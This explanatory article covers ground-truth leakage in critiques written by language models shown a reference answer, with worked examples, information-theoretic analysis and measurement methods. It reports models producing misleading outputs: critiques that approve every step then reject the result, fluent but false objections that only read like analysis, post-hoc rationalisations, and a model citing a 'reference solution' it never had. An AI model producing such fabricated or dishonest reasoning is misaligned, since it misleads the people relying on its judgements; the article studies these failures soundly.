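# Ground-truth leakage in critiques written by language models that are shown the reference answer

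## Why is a model shown the answer when it writes a critique, and what counts as leakage?

A critique is a text in which a language model judges another model's answer to a problem. Developers produce critiques by the tens of thousands, mostly to train models that find errors, and sometimes as feedback to the model that made the error. To keep the critiques accurate, they commonly show the model writing them the correct answer, or "ground truth". The model that later learns from the critique, or receives it as feedback, does not have that answer. Ground-truth leakage is a fault in which the critique states the answer or makes a judgement that nobody could have reached without it.

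### What a critique contains and who has the answer

A critique assesses a candidate solution to a problem, meaning an answer and the steps that lead to it. *Self-Evolving Critique Abilities in Large Language Models* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2025) splits a critique into a comment on each step, a conclusion and a correction. The conclusion, or verdict, states whether the solution is right and, if not, which step goes wrong first. In other work, the verdict may be a score. The correction keeps the steps before the error and completes the solution correctly. Many critiques are much shorter, and some are a single sentence. Only the verdict is easy to check against an answer key, and *RealCritic* (2025), a benchmark for critiques, warns that a model can judge a solution correctly without offering any useful analysis.

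People wrote critiques for training before language models did. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained OpenAI models on critiques that human labellers had written of summaries. For toy tasks such as adding two six-digit numbers, they used a hand-coded program that named a wrong digit and its correct value. Today the writer, which generates the critiques, is usually a language model. The critic is the model trained on those critiques. The reference is the correct material shown to the writer, either the bare final answer (a reference answer) or a worked solution or explanation (a reference rationale).

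| Role | What it has | What it produces |
|---|---|---|
| Writer | Problem, candidate solution, often the reference | Critiques, for training or as feedback |
| Critic | Problem, candidate solution | Critiques of its own, after training on the writer's |
| Recipient of feedback | Problem, its own candidate solution, a critique | A revised solution |

Let *x* be the problem, *y* the candidate solution, *r* the reference answer and *c* the critique. The writer samples *c* from a distribution *p*(*c* | *x*, *y*, *r*). Training then adjusts the critic to raise log π(*c* | *x*, *y*), the log-probability it assigns to the same critique given only the problem and candidate. Researchers call *r* privileged information, meaning that it is available when the training data are made but not when the trained model is used.

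### Why the writer gets the reference

A model that writes a critique without seeing the reference answer (blind generation) tends strongly to agree with what it reads, which Tang and colleagues call "rubber-stamping". *DeepCritic* (2025) describes a milder form, in which comments on individual steps are brief and superficial and often repeat the candidate's own reasoning.

If a model judges solutions without seeing the answer, discarding every critique whose verdict disagrees with the answer key still leaves many critiques with poor reasoning, because guessing gets a yes-or-no verdict right half the time. Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2024) describe this problem in *Generative Verifiers*. They instead gave the model a reference solution when it wrote critiques, because errors are easier to point out with a correct solution alongside. The reference could be any model's solution that reached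 the correct final answer.

A model writing a critique sometimes lacks facts rather than skill. *ExComm* (2026) gives its critic model a full reference solution, partly because of tasks like those in GAIA, a benchmark in which AI agents use tools such as web search. Without the intermediate results that a search returned, the critic is prone to misjudge the agent's work. Using a better model does not solve this problem. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) tested three judge models, whose prices differed 10- to 17-fold, with and without the source material behind the text they were judging. On a benchmark of labelled claims, the best judge without the source reached a balanced accuracy of 0.587, where 0.5 is chance, while the worst judge with the source reached 0.775. Source material is not the same as a reference answer, but the same reasoning applies, because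 even a more skilled model cannot recover a fact that its input does not contain.

Showing a model the reference answer can improve its grading and feedback, but the gains vary. In *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026), five models graded answers to British school exam and textbook questions. Giving them the official solution reduced every model's average error, measured as a share of the available marks. The error fell from 0.131 to 0.083 for GPT-5.2, from 0.185 to 0.112 for DeepSeek, and only from 0.112 to 0.101 for Grok. In *What Drives Interactive Improvement from Feedback?* (2026), Cupiał, Pobłocki and colleagues had a teacher model comment on a student model's failed attempts. On a set of linguistics puzzles, giving the teacher the answer raised the share of problems the student solved within ten attempts from 19.5% to 46.3%. On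 olympiad mathematics, it raised accuracy averaged over the attempts only from 42.8% to 47.5%. Some of the improvement may come from the teacher revealing the answer, so Cupiał and colleagues treat these runs as an upper bound.

The reference also changes how a model reaches its verdict. In *Judges Follow the Reference*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied models that judge single values in an AI agent's tool calls, such as the vehicle ID in a request to a car rental service. In one experiment, they moved the source of the correct value into a list of eight entries and cut off the end of the list. In one version the correct entry stayed visible, and in the other it was cut off while a wrong entry remained in view. When the correct entry was cut off, all four judges in this test tended to rank the visible wrong value above the right one, whereas a judge that merely lacked information should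 have become unsure. They ranked the right value higher in only about 27% to 40% of comparisons, below the 50% expected from guessing.

A further test added snippets of text that happened to contain a wrong value. Three of the four judges then accepted between 28 and 49 of 59 wrong values, while the largest, a 27-billion-parameter model, accepted 2. These judges returned only a probability that the value was correct, without written reasoning, so the results apply only by analogy to models that write long critiques. But a model that is shown the reference can take the same shortcut, comparing the last line of the candidate with the last line of the reference and reaching a verdict before it examines any of the steps.

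### From rationalization to critique pipelines

The practice of showing a model the answer and then training it as if it had not seen the answer goes back to *STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which teaches a model to reason from its own explanations. The model writes a rationale (a step-by-step explanation) and an answer for each question in a dataset. The researchers keep the rationales that end in the correct answer, fine-tune the model on them and repeat. The loop eventually stalls because questions the model gets wrong contribute nothing to training.

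Their remedy is "rationalization". For each question the model gets wrong, they put the correct answer into the prompt as a hint and ask for a rationale that leads to it. Then they delete the hint from the training example, "as if the model had come up with the rationale without the hint".

The question in their sample prompt is where you put your grapes just before checking out, and "grocery cart" is marked as correct. The explanation that follows is that the answer should be a place where grocery items go before checkout, and that of the choices a grocery cart makes the most sense. Someone who had never seen the hint could have written the same explanation. On a harder question, though, the same procedure may produce a post-hoc rationalisation, an argument constructed to reach the marked option. The filter does little to prevent this, because it only checks that the rationale ends in the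 right answer, which is easy for a model that has been told the answer. Even so, a 6-billion-parameter model trained this way reached 72.5% on a test of commonsense questions, against 73.0% for a model thirty times its size. This suggests that reasoning written backwards from the answer can be good training material, although it is difficult to tell which rationales are good.

Human annotators were shown the correct answer for writing critiques before models were. *Shepherd* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2023) describes a critic model built at Meta partly from the work of paid experts, who saw the correct output next to the candidate so that they could spot errors more easily. The annotation guidelines already addressed the risk that annotators would simply copy the correct output. In one example, a woman thinks of dropping her dancing class and a man advises her to stick with it, but the candidate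 answer says he suggests a more interesting class. The guidelines call the critique "Continue her dancing class" bad because it merely copies the correct output. The good critique cites the man's advice and notes that it does not imply a change of class. The guidelines also fault critiques that offer a correction without justifying it.

By August 2024, Zhang and colleagues had a model writing critiques with the reference answer in view. They removed the reference before fine-tuning "so that there is no train/test mismatch". This makes the inputs look the same in training and in use, but the fine-tuned model still learns from critiques that were written with the reference in view.

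AutoMathCritique, a pipeline from the same year, did this on a larger scale. Xi, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing LLM Reasoning via Critique Models with Test-Time and Training-Time Supervision*, used it to collect 76,321 critiques of solutions to school and competition mathematics problems, with GPT-4o as the writer. How much GPT-4o got to see depended on where the flawed solution came from:

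- If a smaller model had simply been sampled until it failed, GPT-4o received a correct solution to compare with.
- If the researchers had branched off from a correct solution at some step, with the randomness turned up, it received the correct solution and the likely starting point of the error.
- If they had told the model to plant a mistake, it received the exact location and a description of the mistake.

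GPT-4o received no extra material for correct candidate solutions, and the researchers kept its critique only if it approved every step. Since extra material accompanied only flawed solutions, GPT-4o could tell from its presence that a solution was flawed and only had to explain why. The researchers then trained the critic on the problem, the candidate solution and the finished critique, without the extra material.

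### Four critiques of one wrong price

A small example makes it easier to say what can go wrong in such a critique. A shop cuts a price of 80 by 25% and then raises it by 25%. What is the final price? The candidate solution runs as follows:

1. The price first falls by 25%.
2. It then rises by 25%.
3. The two changes are equal and opposite, so they cancel.
4. The final price is 80.

The reference answer is 75. Any current model can solve this problem unaided, so it stands in for one at the limit of the writer's ability. A writer with the reference might produce these four critiques.

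> *Citing the reference:* "According to the reference solution, the final price is 75. The candidate's answer of 80 is therefore incorrect."

> *Asserting the answer:* "Step 3 is wrong. The final price is 75, not 80. The solution is incorrect."

> This critique approves each step and then rejects the final answer: "Step 1 is correct. Step 2 is correct. Step 3 is correct, since the two percentages are the same. The final answer is incorrect."

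> *Sound:* "Step 3 is wrong. The cut takes 20 off 80 and leaves 60. The rise is 25% of 60, which is 15, not 20, so the final price is 75. The solution is incorrect."

All four reach the right verdict, and a filter that looked only at verdicts would keep all four.

The critique that cites the reference points to a document the critic will never have. This happens in practice. *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a pipeline for code that gives the writer hints drawn from test results and discards critiques that explicitly refer to the hints. That rule would not remove the asserting critique, because it mentions no source. The asserting critique identifies the right step but doesn't explain why it fails, and a reader can confirm the 75 only by solving the problem from scratch.

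Both are cases of explicit leakage: *the critique states the reference answer without deriving it, or refers to the reference.*

The critique that approves every step and then rejects the result never mentions the number 75 or a reference. If steps 1 to 3 all hold, the price is 80, so the critique's own reasoning supports accepting the result. The rejection can only have come from comparing 80 with something outside the text. Tang and colleagues found this pattern when their critique writer compared each candidate with a correct solution. Some critiques approved all the intermediate steps, then suddenly declared the last one wrong when the answers differed.

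This is hidden dependence: *the critique never mentions the reference, but its claims or verdict could not have been reached without it.*

Explicit leakage is a property of the text, and a reader with the answer key can usually see it. Hidden dependence is counterfactual, meaning that without the reference, the writer would not have reached the same verdict or claim from the problem and the candidate alone. In the critique that approves and then rejects the candidate, the contradiction reveals the dependence. A more fluent writer would avoid the contradiction. It might use the reference to reject 80 and then fault step 1 for "taking the percentage of the wrong amount", which is false but reads like analysis.

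The definition also depends on whether the claims could have been reached without the reference, not on how the writer reached them. Suppose the writer of the sound critique looked at the 75 first and worked backwards from it to the 60. The critique would be just as good, because every number in it follows from the problem, and someone without the reference could follow it or write it. If leakage depended only on how a critique was written, every critique from a writer with a reference would count, including STaR's grocery-cart explanation, and the term would no longer separate good training data from bad.

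### Hard cases

**A critique that derives the correct value.** The sound critique derives the number 75, so it is not leakage under the definition, although a program that searched for the reference answer would flag it. A real example appears in the printed output of the critic that Zhang and colleagues trained. A word problem says that two streaming services cost $10 each, with 20% off for taking both. The candidate overlooks the word "each" and charges $8 for the pair. Under the heading "Expected Answer", the critic writes that the pair costs $20, or $16 after the discount. The critic had no reference answer at that point and worked the figure out from the problem, although the heading suggests that it was copying one.

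It can be unclear how much derivation a critique needs before it states the answer. In a sample that Xi and colleagues print from their data, the problem asks how many positive whole numbers *x* satisfy *x*² + 4*x* + 4 < 20. The candidate solution rewrites this as (*x* + 2)² < 16 and arrives at 5. The critique correctly explains that the right-hand side should still be 20, but then states that "the correct count is 2" without showing how the corrected inequality leads to it. The missing step is short (*x* + 2 can be at most 4, so *x* is 1 or 2), and one could reasonably let it pass, though a similar jump on an olympiad problem might skip a page of work. Read literally, the definition still counts this as explicit leakage, even though the critique's diagnosis is sound.

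*In-Place Feedback* (2025) instead counts any explicit statement of the ground-truth answer in feedback as leakage, even if the critique derives that answer. This makes sense for feedback in tests, where the recipient is meant to find the answer itself. But using this definition to filter a critic's training data would remove a sound critique that derives the answer and keep one that approves every step and then rejects the result without stating it.

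A critique can give away the answer without stating it. If it says only that the final price is 5 below the original 80, the reader can subtract to get 75. This hint restates the reference answer without deriving it, so it counts as explicit leakage. A critique that says to multiply 80 by 0.75 and the result by 1.25 also determines the answer, but those steps come from the wording of the problem, and a writer without the reference could have written them.

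*Beyond Repeated Sampling* (2026) uses a judge model to screen hints for leakage. The judge must answer yes if a hint states the answer or a mathematically equivalent expression, and no if the hint only describes methods or partial setups. These can be hard to tell apart, since the product 80 × 0.75 × 1.25 fits both descriptions. Cupiał and colleagues asked their judge a looser question, whether the teacher had leaked confidential information that trivially helped the student, and it flagged no more than 5% of responses. That wording would cover "5 below the original price", but the judge has to decide what counts as "trivially".

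For critiques used in training, the better test of leakage is whether the writer needed the reference answer to produce the hint. Checking only whether the text reveals the answer doesn't work for questions with two possible answers. If a candidate says "true" and a critique calls that wrong, the critique reveals the answer even if the writer found the error without using the reference.

**A critique that rejects a valid method.** Another candidate solution applies the rise first, which is valid because the order of the two changes does not matter. The price goes from 80 to 100, and 25% off 100 gives the correct answer, 75. The reference solution applies the discount first, so its intermediate price is 60. A writer that checks the candidate line by line against the reference may object that "the intermediate price should be 60, not 100" and mark the solution wrong. If the same writer would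 have accepted the solution without seeing the reference, this is hidden dependence. It is worse than in the critique that approved every step, where the reference at least led to a true verdict.

The text alone cannot prove that the reference caused the objection, because a rigid writer might have raised it without seeing the reference. But experiments show that references do cause errors like this. In the physics grading study, the researchers gave the models a deliberately false official solution. The models then gave close to zero marks to a cluster of correct student answers because they differed from it, although they still ranked the answers in roughly the right order. Correct references can also do harm. Kumar and colleagues found that a correct reference helped judges on questions with a single answer. On news summaries, where many different texts are acceptable, adding a correct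 reference summary to the article removed 82% of the precision that the judge had gained from the article. Mathematics falls somewhere between, with one right answer and many routes to it. Searching for the reference answer doesn't help detect this kind of critique, because the candidate has already written that answer, 75.

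## Why would a critic trained on such critiques fail without the answer?

A critic trained on these critiques must write its own without seeing the reference answer, even in places where the original writer's words depended on it. A short calculation shows what the critic will write there.

### What an ideal critic learns

Training lowers the average of −log π(*c* | *x*, *y*), the critic's loss on the writer's critiques. With logarithms to base 2, the loss is in bits. Suppose that several references are compatible with the same problem and candidate, and that each occurs with probability *P*(*r* | *x*, *y*). The critiques that the critic sees for this problem and candidate then come from a blend of the writer's distributions:

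*m*(*c* | *x*, *y*) = Σ*ᵣ* *P*(*r* | *x*, *y*) *p*(*c* | *x*, *y*, *r*)

The critic's average loss on critiques drawn from *m* equals the entropy of *m* (its unpredictability) plus KL(*m* ‖ π), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far π is from *m*. The entropy of *m* splits again, into the part that remains once the reference is known and the part that the reference would remove. This gives

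average loss = *H*(*C* | *X*, *Y*, *R*) + *I*(*C*; *R* | *X*, *Y*) + KL(*m* ‖ π)

The *H* term is ordinary variation, such as the choice of wording, which even a critic with the reference could not predict. Training can change only the divergence, which is zero when π equals *m* and positive otherwise, so the best possible critic reproduces the blend. Its loss is still higher than that of a critic with the reference by the conditional mutual information *I*(*C*; *R* | *X*, *Y*), which measures how much the critique reveals about the reference beyond what the problem and candidate already reveal.

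Hossain, Kousar and Tourni (2026) prove the same result for individual tokens in *Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning*. They study self-distillation, which trains a model to match the predictions it makes when given extra context, in this case a reference solution. They also show that the blend is on average at least as uncertain as the distributions it combines.

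The ideal critic blends critiques by writing each one as often as the writer did, not by combining them into a compromise. If half the compatible references lead the writer to say "step 2 is wrong" and half lead it to say "step 4 is wrong", the ideal critic writes each sentence half the time. It never writes "either step 2 or step 4 is wrong", because the writer never did. The same applies to critiques that approve every step and then reject the result. If the writer rejected 30% of the solutions whose steps it had approved, and nothing visible distinguishes the rejected ones, the ideal critic will reject a random 30% of the solutions whose steps it approves.

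A teacher that always succeeds at a task may still teach a student nothing. *PAST* (2026) proves this with an example in which a student model must write a string of identical bits. The student chooses each bit by a fair coin flip, so a ten-bit string passes once in 512 attempts on average. The teacher sees the student's finished attempt and recommends its last bit at every position, so a string written by the teacher always passes. But the bits the student has written so far don't predict that last bit. Averaged over attempts, the teacher therefore recommends 0 and 1 equally often at each position, and training on its advice doesn't change the student.

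This result depends on the student receiving advice on its own attempts. If it had trained on strings the teacher wrote, it would have learned to repeat its first bit and would pass every time. Fine-tuning a critic on a writer's finished critiques is closer to this second case. But consistency is enough in the puzzle only because any constant string passes. A critic that commits to a wrong value early and sticks to it writes a coherent critique of an error that isn't there.

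### When the problem already determines the answer

The formula awkwardly implies that the critic should have no handicap in mathematics. The shop problem has one right answer, and in principle the problem alone is enough to determine that it is 75. Since only one reference answer is compatible with the problem, the blend is the writer's own distribution, and *I*(*C*; *R* | *X*, *Y*) is zero.

In *Self-Distilled RLVR*, Yang, Qin and colleagues (2026) derive the same split for self-distillation and give two reasons to treat the term as positive. The first is that a question can have many valid worked solutions. This is a good reason when the reference is a rationale. If some references for the shop problem apply the cut first and others apply the rise first, a writer that holds solutions to the reference's order will raise objections that no critic, however capable, could predict. The reason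 does not apply when the reference is only a final answer. The second reason is that the student cannot work out the reference from the question, so the reference remains uncertain to it. That is true, but mutual information in Claude Shannon's standard sense assumes a reader with unlimited computing power, who would not be uncertain. Hossain and colleagues acknowledge that a sufficiently capable student could infer information about the reference from the problem.

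Some critics lack facts, such as an AI agent's search results. They can't work these out by reasoning, so Shannon's term is positive in those cases. In mathematics, though, the critic usually lacks the ability to do the calculation or enough space to do it.

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, offer a measure that takes this into account. They replace the unlimited reader with a set *V* of permitted predictors, for instance all the functions that a given network can compute with different weights. The *V*-entropy of a critique given some input *z* is the lowest average loss that any member of the set can reach:

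*H*ᵥ(*C* | *Z*) = inf over *f* in *V* of the average of −log *f*[*z*](*c*)

The *V*-information in an input is the amount by which it lowers this loss. The set *V* must include predictors that ignore their input, so that extra input never makes the best predictor worse. If *V* contains every possible function, *V*-information equals Shannon mutual information.

Their example is an encrypted message. It carries as much information about its topic as the plain text does for a reader with unlimited time, but almost none for any realistic reader. Decrypting the message creates usable information, whereas in Shannon's theory processing can never add information. A hard problem similarly contains its answer in a form that a weak critic cannot read.

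For critiques, the measure has to set aside what the critic already knows from the problem and candidate. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, supply this version:

*I*ᵥ(*R* → *C* | *X*, *Y*) = *H*ᵥ(*C* | *X*, *Y*) − *H*ᵥ(*C* | *X*, *Y*, *R*)

It is how many fewer bits a model of the same kind as the critic needs to predict the critique when it has the reference. *REV* (Chen, Brahman and colleagues, 2022) bases its score for written explanations on the same quantity. Unlike Shannon's term, this quantity can be large even when the problem has a single answer, and it should shrink as the critic gets better at solving problems.

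An experiment by Hossain and colleagues fits that prediction, although its models solved problems rather than criticised solutions. They took unsuccessful attempts by two small Qwen3 models, cut them off at various points, and had the same model continue each one with different material in its prompt. The table gives the share of continuations that reached the right answer.

| Material in the prompt | 1.7 billion parameters | 4 billion parameters |
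|---|---|---|
| Problem only | 37% | 50% |
| Solution to an unrelated problem | 32% | 37% |
| Final answer only | 61% | 59% |
| Full reference solution | 77% | 67% |

The full solution raised the smaller model's score by 40 percentage points and the larger one's by 17. If the models had been missing facts, greater size should have helped much less. The comparison isn't exact, because each model continued its own failed attempts, and the larger model may have failed on harder problems.

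*V*-information can understate the problem in practice because it describes the best predictor in the set, which training may not find. Hewitt and colleagues note that the measure does not account for how many examples a model needs to learn. A large network can also memorise. Each training example comes with one particular reference, so each update moves the model towards that reference instead of towards the blend. These effects cancel on average, but Yang and colleagues argue that they build up over a training run until the weights store links between particular problems and their references. A critic could then predict the critiques of its training problems very well without doing any better on new ones.

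### What it costs to name a value

Suppose a critic faces many problems that are too hard to solve at a glance. It can narrow each answer down to two values, to which it gives probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. It is well calibrated, so the value it favours is right in 60% of cases. The critiques it was trained on all state the answer without deriving it, as in "The final price is 75, not 80."

The writer has the reference and names the right value with probability 1, which costs −log₂ 1 = 0 bits. The critic's cost is −log₂ 0.6 = 0.74 bits when its favoured value is right and −log₂ 0.4 = 1.32 bits when the rival is right. The average is

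0.6 × 0.74 + 0.4 × 1.32 ≈ 0.97 bits

No critic limited to this knowledge can achieve a lower average loss. If it gave the more likely value a probability of 0.9, its average loss would rise to 1.42 bits. Training therefore rewards the critic for keeping its probabilities calibrated at 0.6 and 0.4, but the reader of the critique sees only one value, stated as flatly as in every training example. If the critic always names the more likely value, it is wrong 40% of the time. If it picks a value at random according to its probabilities, as language models often do when they generate text, it is wrong 48% of the time.

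Phrases that cite the reference are different because a blind critic can predict them perfectly. A writer that begins "According to the reference solution" does so whatever the reference contains, so those words add nothing to the critic's training loss, and training does not discourage them. Yang and colleagues print an output in which a model trained by self-distillation appeals to a "reference solution" that was not in its input.

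The loss on the value nearly disappears if the critique derives it first. The sound critique of the shop problem does this in four short calculations, each easy once the previous result is written down, so the critic learns a procedure it can carry out without the reference. If it is 99.9% sure of each calculation, the four together add about 0.05 bits of loss on average, and the final value is wrong about 0.4% of the time.

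The order of a text matters to observers with limited computing power, as Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, even though the total information under Shannon's measure is the same whichever part comes first. Language models learn English better from left to right than in reverse, and cryptography relies on functions that are easy to compute but hard to invert. A critic has to guess the number if its critique states 75 before deriving it, but only has to add if the same sentences put the derivation first.

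This affects even the sound critique, which contains no leakage but opens with "Step 3 is wrong" and does the arithmetic afterwards. A critic trained to write those words first has to judge step 3 before it has calculated anything. It would do better to reason before it starts the critique, or put the verdict at the end.

A derivation can also contain a valid step that the critic would be unlikely to find without the reference. On an olympiad problem, a writer that has read the reference may open with the one substitution that works. Every later line follows, and a reader can check it, but the writer got the substitution from the reference. If the critic would have tried that substitution once in a thousand attempts, the choice alone requires about 10 bits of information, far more than guessing between two values.

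### How privileged information can help a learner

The theory of learning with privileged information began with an observation about human teachers, who give explanations, comments and comparisons along with the right answers. In *A new learning paradigm*, Vashist and Vapnik (2009) proposed that learning algorithms should use such material too. Vapnik and Izmailov (2015), in *Learning Using Privileged Information*, give the example of a program that must recognise cancer in biopsy images. It has a pathologist's written reports for the training images, but the goal is a rule that works from the image alone.

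Vapnik and Izmailov remark that no rule based on the reports can beat the best possible rule based on the images, because everything in the reports came from the images. Similarly, a reference answer that follows from the problem tells an unlimited learner nothing new. In both cases, the extra material helps by making learning faster.

If some rule in the permitted set classifies all the training examples correctly, the bound on the learner's error shrinks in proportion to 1/*n*, where *n* is the number of examples. Otherwise it shrinks only in proportion to 1/√*n*. Vapnik and Izmailov illustrate the difference as 320 examples against 100,000 for the same guarantee. A teacher that could state how far each example deviates from the best rule would restore the faster rate, because the learner would no longer have to estimate those deviations. Real teachers do not know these deviations, so the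 actual gain in speed depends on how well they choose their explanations.

Another of their methods learns to predict the privileged information from the ordinary input. They tested it on detecting targets in aerial images from a low-resolution camera, with images from a high-resolution camera available only in training. The program learned to estimate the high-resolution features from the low-resolution ones and used the estimates as additional inputs. With 192 training examples, this closed almost 70% of the gap in error rate between the two cameras.

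The estimate of each feature is its average over the privileged information compatible with the input, and the same operation produces the blend *m*. Averaging works here because the features are numbers, and a value halfway between two possible values is a reasonable guess. It doesn't work for critiques, because there is no sentence halfway between "the price is 75" and "the price is 85". The privileged information in the biopsy example also only helps the learner choose a rule for producing the diagnosis, whereas the reference in critique training can end up in the text that the critic has to produce.

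Imitation learning, where a program learns to act by copying an expert, has a similar problem when the expert can see something the program can't. Suppose a driver hears traffic reports and leaves the motorway before each jam. A learner who copies the driver without hearing the reports will leave the motorway at unpredictable moments. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a review of self-distillation, describes earlier proofs that imitation averages out whatever only the expert can see, which leaves an "imitation gap" and can produce poor behaviour. The review concludes that privileged information is riskier the more it presupposes the solution, because the student may memorise it instead of learning from it. By that standard, a reference answer is riskier than a note that a program failed a test.

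### When the reference only steers the writer

The reference answer may simply help the writer find reasoning that a critic who hasn't seen it could also have produced, as with STaR's explanation about the grocery cart.

An idealised case shows how small the mismatch can be. Suppose the writer behaves as if it wrote critiques blind, without the reference, and then used the reference only to pick one that reaches the right conclusion. If a fraction *a* of its blind critiques reach it, each of those becomes 1/*a* times as likely and the rest are never chosen. The divergence from blind writing is then exactly log₂(1/*a*) bits for the whole critique, which may be hundreds of words long. This is 1 bit if half the blind critiques reach the right conclusion and 3 bits if one in eight do.

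A small divergence is not enough, however. The bare assertion that the price is 75 diverges little, since a blind writer would have guessed 75 in 60% of cases, but training on correct guesses does not make the next guess any better. For the critic to learn something it can use, the problem and candidate must also contain a reason to prefer the chosen step over the alternatives, as they do for a calculation but not for a lucky guess. The critic must also be able to recognise that reason. When the writer is a much stronger model, reasoning that it could easily have found blind may still be beyond the critic's ability.

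In *Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models*, Penaloza, Vattikonda and colleagues (2026) build part of this condition into training. They train tool-using AI agents, with one model acting as both a teacher that sees privileged information and a student that does not. Training rewards the teacher for completing the task and penalises it for departing from what the student would have done. This favours successful behaviour that the student might plausibly have produced itself, but it does not guarantee that the student can tell when to use it.

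The reference may also matter less than it appears. Shrestha and Tessier (2026), in *Rethinking Privileged Information in On-Policy Self-Distillation*, found that models trained to solve problems sometimes improved more when the teacher saw the solution to a different problem, so some of the gain may come from reasoning the models could already do.

The condition is easiest to meet where the model needs the reference least. Hossain and colleagues cut off attempts that had originally reached the right answer and had the smaller model finish them. It finished 95% correctly by itself and 99% with the reference, so a student that copies the informed model on these attempts is copying what it can nearly always do already. On attempts that had originally failed, the reference raised the success rate from 37% to 77%, so much of what the informed model does there is beyond the student. Developers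 give a critique writer the reference mainly for problems it cannot judge reliably alone, and a critic of similar ability will struggle with the same problems.

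## How can leakage be measured?

A program or a reader can find explicit leakage in the text of a critique, but hidden dependence on the reference answer is harder to measure. The tests that take the least work use only the finished text. More demanding tests involve training a second model to detect what the text reveals about the reference answer, or running the critique model again with the reference removed or changed.

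### Searching for the answer

The simplest test searches the critique for the exact text of the reference answer. These invented critiques show how it can miss leakage or report leakage where there is none.

| Reference answer | Critique | Does the search find it? | Is it leakage? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | "Step 3 drops the minus sign." | Yes | No |
| 12 | "The problem mentions 12 eggs, but the candidate uses 10." | Yes | No |
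| 75 | "The cut leaves 60, and 25% of 60 is 15, so the price is 75." | Yes | No |
| 1/2 | "The probability should be 50%." | No | Yes |
| 17 | "The answer is the only prime between 14 and 18." | No | Yes |
| 75 | "Steps 1 to 3 are correct. The final answer is incorrect." | No | Yes |

Some of these errors are easy to fix. A program can skip step labels and convert fractions, decimals and percentages to one form. It can also skip numbers that appear in the problem, but then it misses a leak when the answer is one of those numbers. Rules like these don't help with the last two rows, where the answer never appears in any form.

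Comparing against blind critiques of the same wrong solutions gives a fairer estimate. If the answer appears in 30% of critiques written with the reference and 22% of those written without it, the reference accounts for about 8 percentage points. That figure still includes both leaked answers and answers that the writer properly derived with help from the reference.

The position of the answer in a critique can also indicate leakage. *Reasoning that Travels* (2026), which examines how one model's reasoning transfers to another, splits the reasoning into segments and records the earliest one that states the correct final answer. In a critique, an answer that appears before any calculation is more suspicious than one that appears after it. But a writer may also state the answer first and justify it afterwards, so position alone cannot show whether the answer leaked.

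### Asking a model to find the leak

Many answers are not single strings. *Reasoning that Travels* uses a DeepSeek model as a judge for MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, and ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles solved by filling in a grid, because the text may give the answer as an option, a paraphrase or a structured solution. The judge reports leakage only when one continuous statement contains the complete answer. For the puzzles, a second judge records which grid cells each segment of the text gets right for the first time. Without that record, a text that revealed all but one cell would count as free of leakage.

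The researchers checked 50 examples from each dataset by hand, which is enough to rule out frequent errors by the judge but not occasional ones. Even if the judge had made no mistakes in 50 examples, its true error rate could be as high as about 6%, at 95% confidence.

The judge in *Beyond Repeated Sampling* receives the correct answer and one hint at a time, with instructions not to solve the problem. This keeps the task simple but lets decisive hints through. If one hint describes the answer as a multiple of 15 and another places it between 70 and 80, neither states the answer, but together they leave only 75. A hint that gives the key substitution for an olympiad problem also passes, because it reveals a method rather than a value.

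A judge could instead assess whether someone without the reference could have written the critique, which is the question that matters for training but is much harder to answer. Seeing the reference may make every step towards it look obvious, but a judge that can't see it won't recognise the answer in the text. One judge could check for stated answers while a second, without the reference, checks whether each claim follows from the problem and the candidate. The second judge would catch a critique that approves every step and then rejects the result, but it would still accept a fluent but false objection to a step it couldn't check.

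### Metrics from research on explanations

Researchers who study explanations dealt with a similar problem before model-written critiques became common. When a model answers a question and explains its answer, they can score the explanation by simulatability, which is how well an observer who sees the explanation can predict the model's answer. An explanation that states the answer, such as "the answer is B", helps the observer most, so a high score doesn't show that the explanation is good.

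Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, proposed a correction, known as LAS. They train a language model as the observer and have it predict each answer from the question alone, from the explanation alone, and from both. An item's gain is 1 if the explanation turns a wrong prediction into a right one, −1 if it does the reverse, and 0 otherwise. If the observer predicts the answer correctly from the explanation alone, the item counts as leaking. The score gives both groups equal weight:

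LAS = ½ × (average gain on leaking items + average gain on non-leaking items)

Suppose 80 of 100 explanations leak and raise the observer's accuracy by 0.35, while the other 20 lower it by 0.05. The raw gain is 0.8 × 0.35 − 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.27, and LAS is (0.35 − 0.05) / 2 = 0.15. A reader cannot tell from the raw gain that the non-leaking explanations are slightly misleading.

Hase and colleagues do not regard leakage as a fault in itself. By their measure, about 85% of human explanations leak the answer on a set of commonsense questions, and about 97% do on a task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. One model explained why marathon runners end up exhausted by writing "if you are running too hard, you are likely to be exhausted", which contains the answer but also gives some reason for it.

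The leakage label is unreliable. Three of the researchers did the observer model's task on 600 items and could recover the answer from the explanation alone in 428. The model had failed on 87 of those, so by the human standard about 41% of the 214 items in its non-leaking group did leak. Human ratings of an explanation's quality are not a safe substitute, because the best predictor of a high rating from crowd workers was whether the explanation gave away the answer.

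LAS also becomes unstable when nearly all explanations leak. If 97 of 100 leak, the remaining three determine half of the score. Changing the gain on one of those three from 0 to 1 raises LAS by 0.17, more than the entire score in the example above. If all 100 leak, computing the score requires dividing by zero. *Logical Satisfiability of Counterfactuals for Faithful Explanations in NLI* (Sia, Belyy and colleagues, 2022) repeats the objection that heavy leakage can overwhelm the balancing of the two groups. It also reports a failure in which explanations generated from the label alone, by a model that had not seen the sentences it was explaining, received a higher LAS (0.068) than explanations generated from the full input (0.047).

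Later metrics change different parts of this calculation. The rationale quality score (RQ) in *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales* (Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith, 2020) measures how much an explanation helps a model predict the correct answer, regardless of what the explained model answered. RQ averages over all items without separating the leaking ones, so it would be 0.27 for the numbers above.

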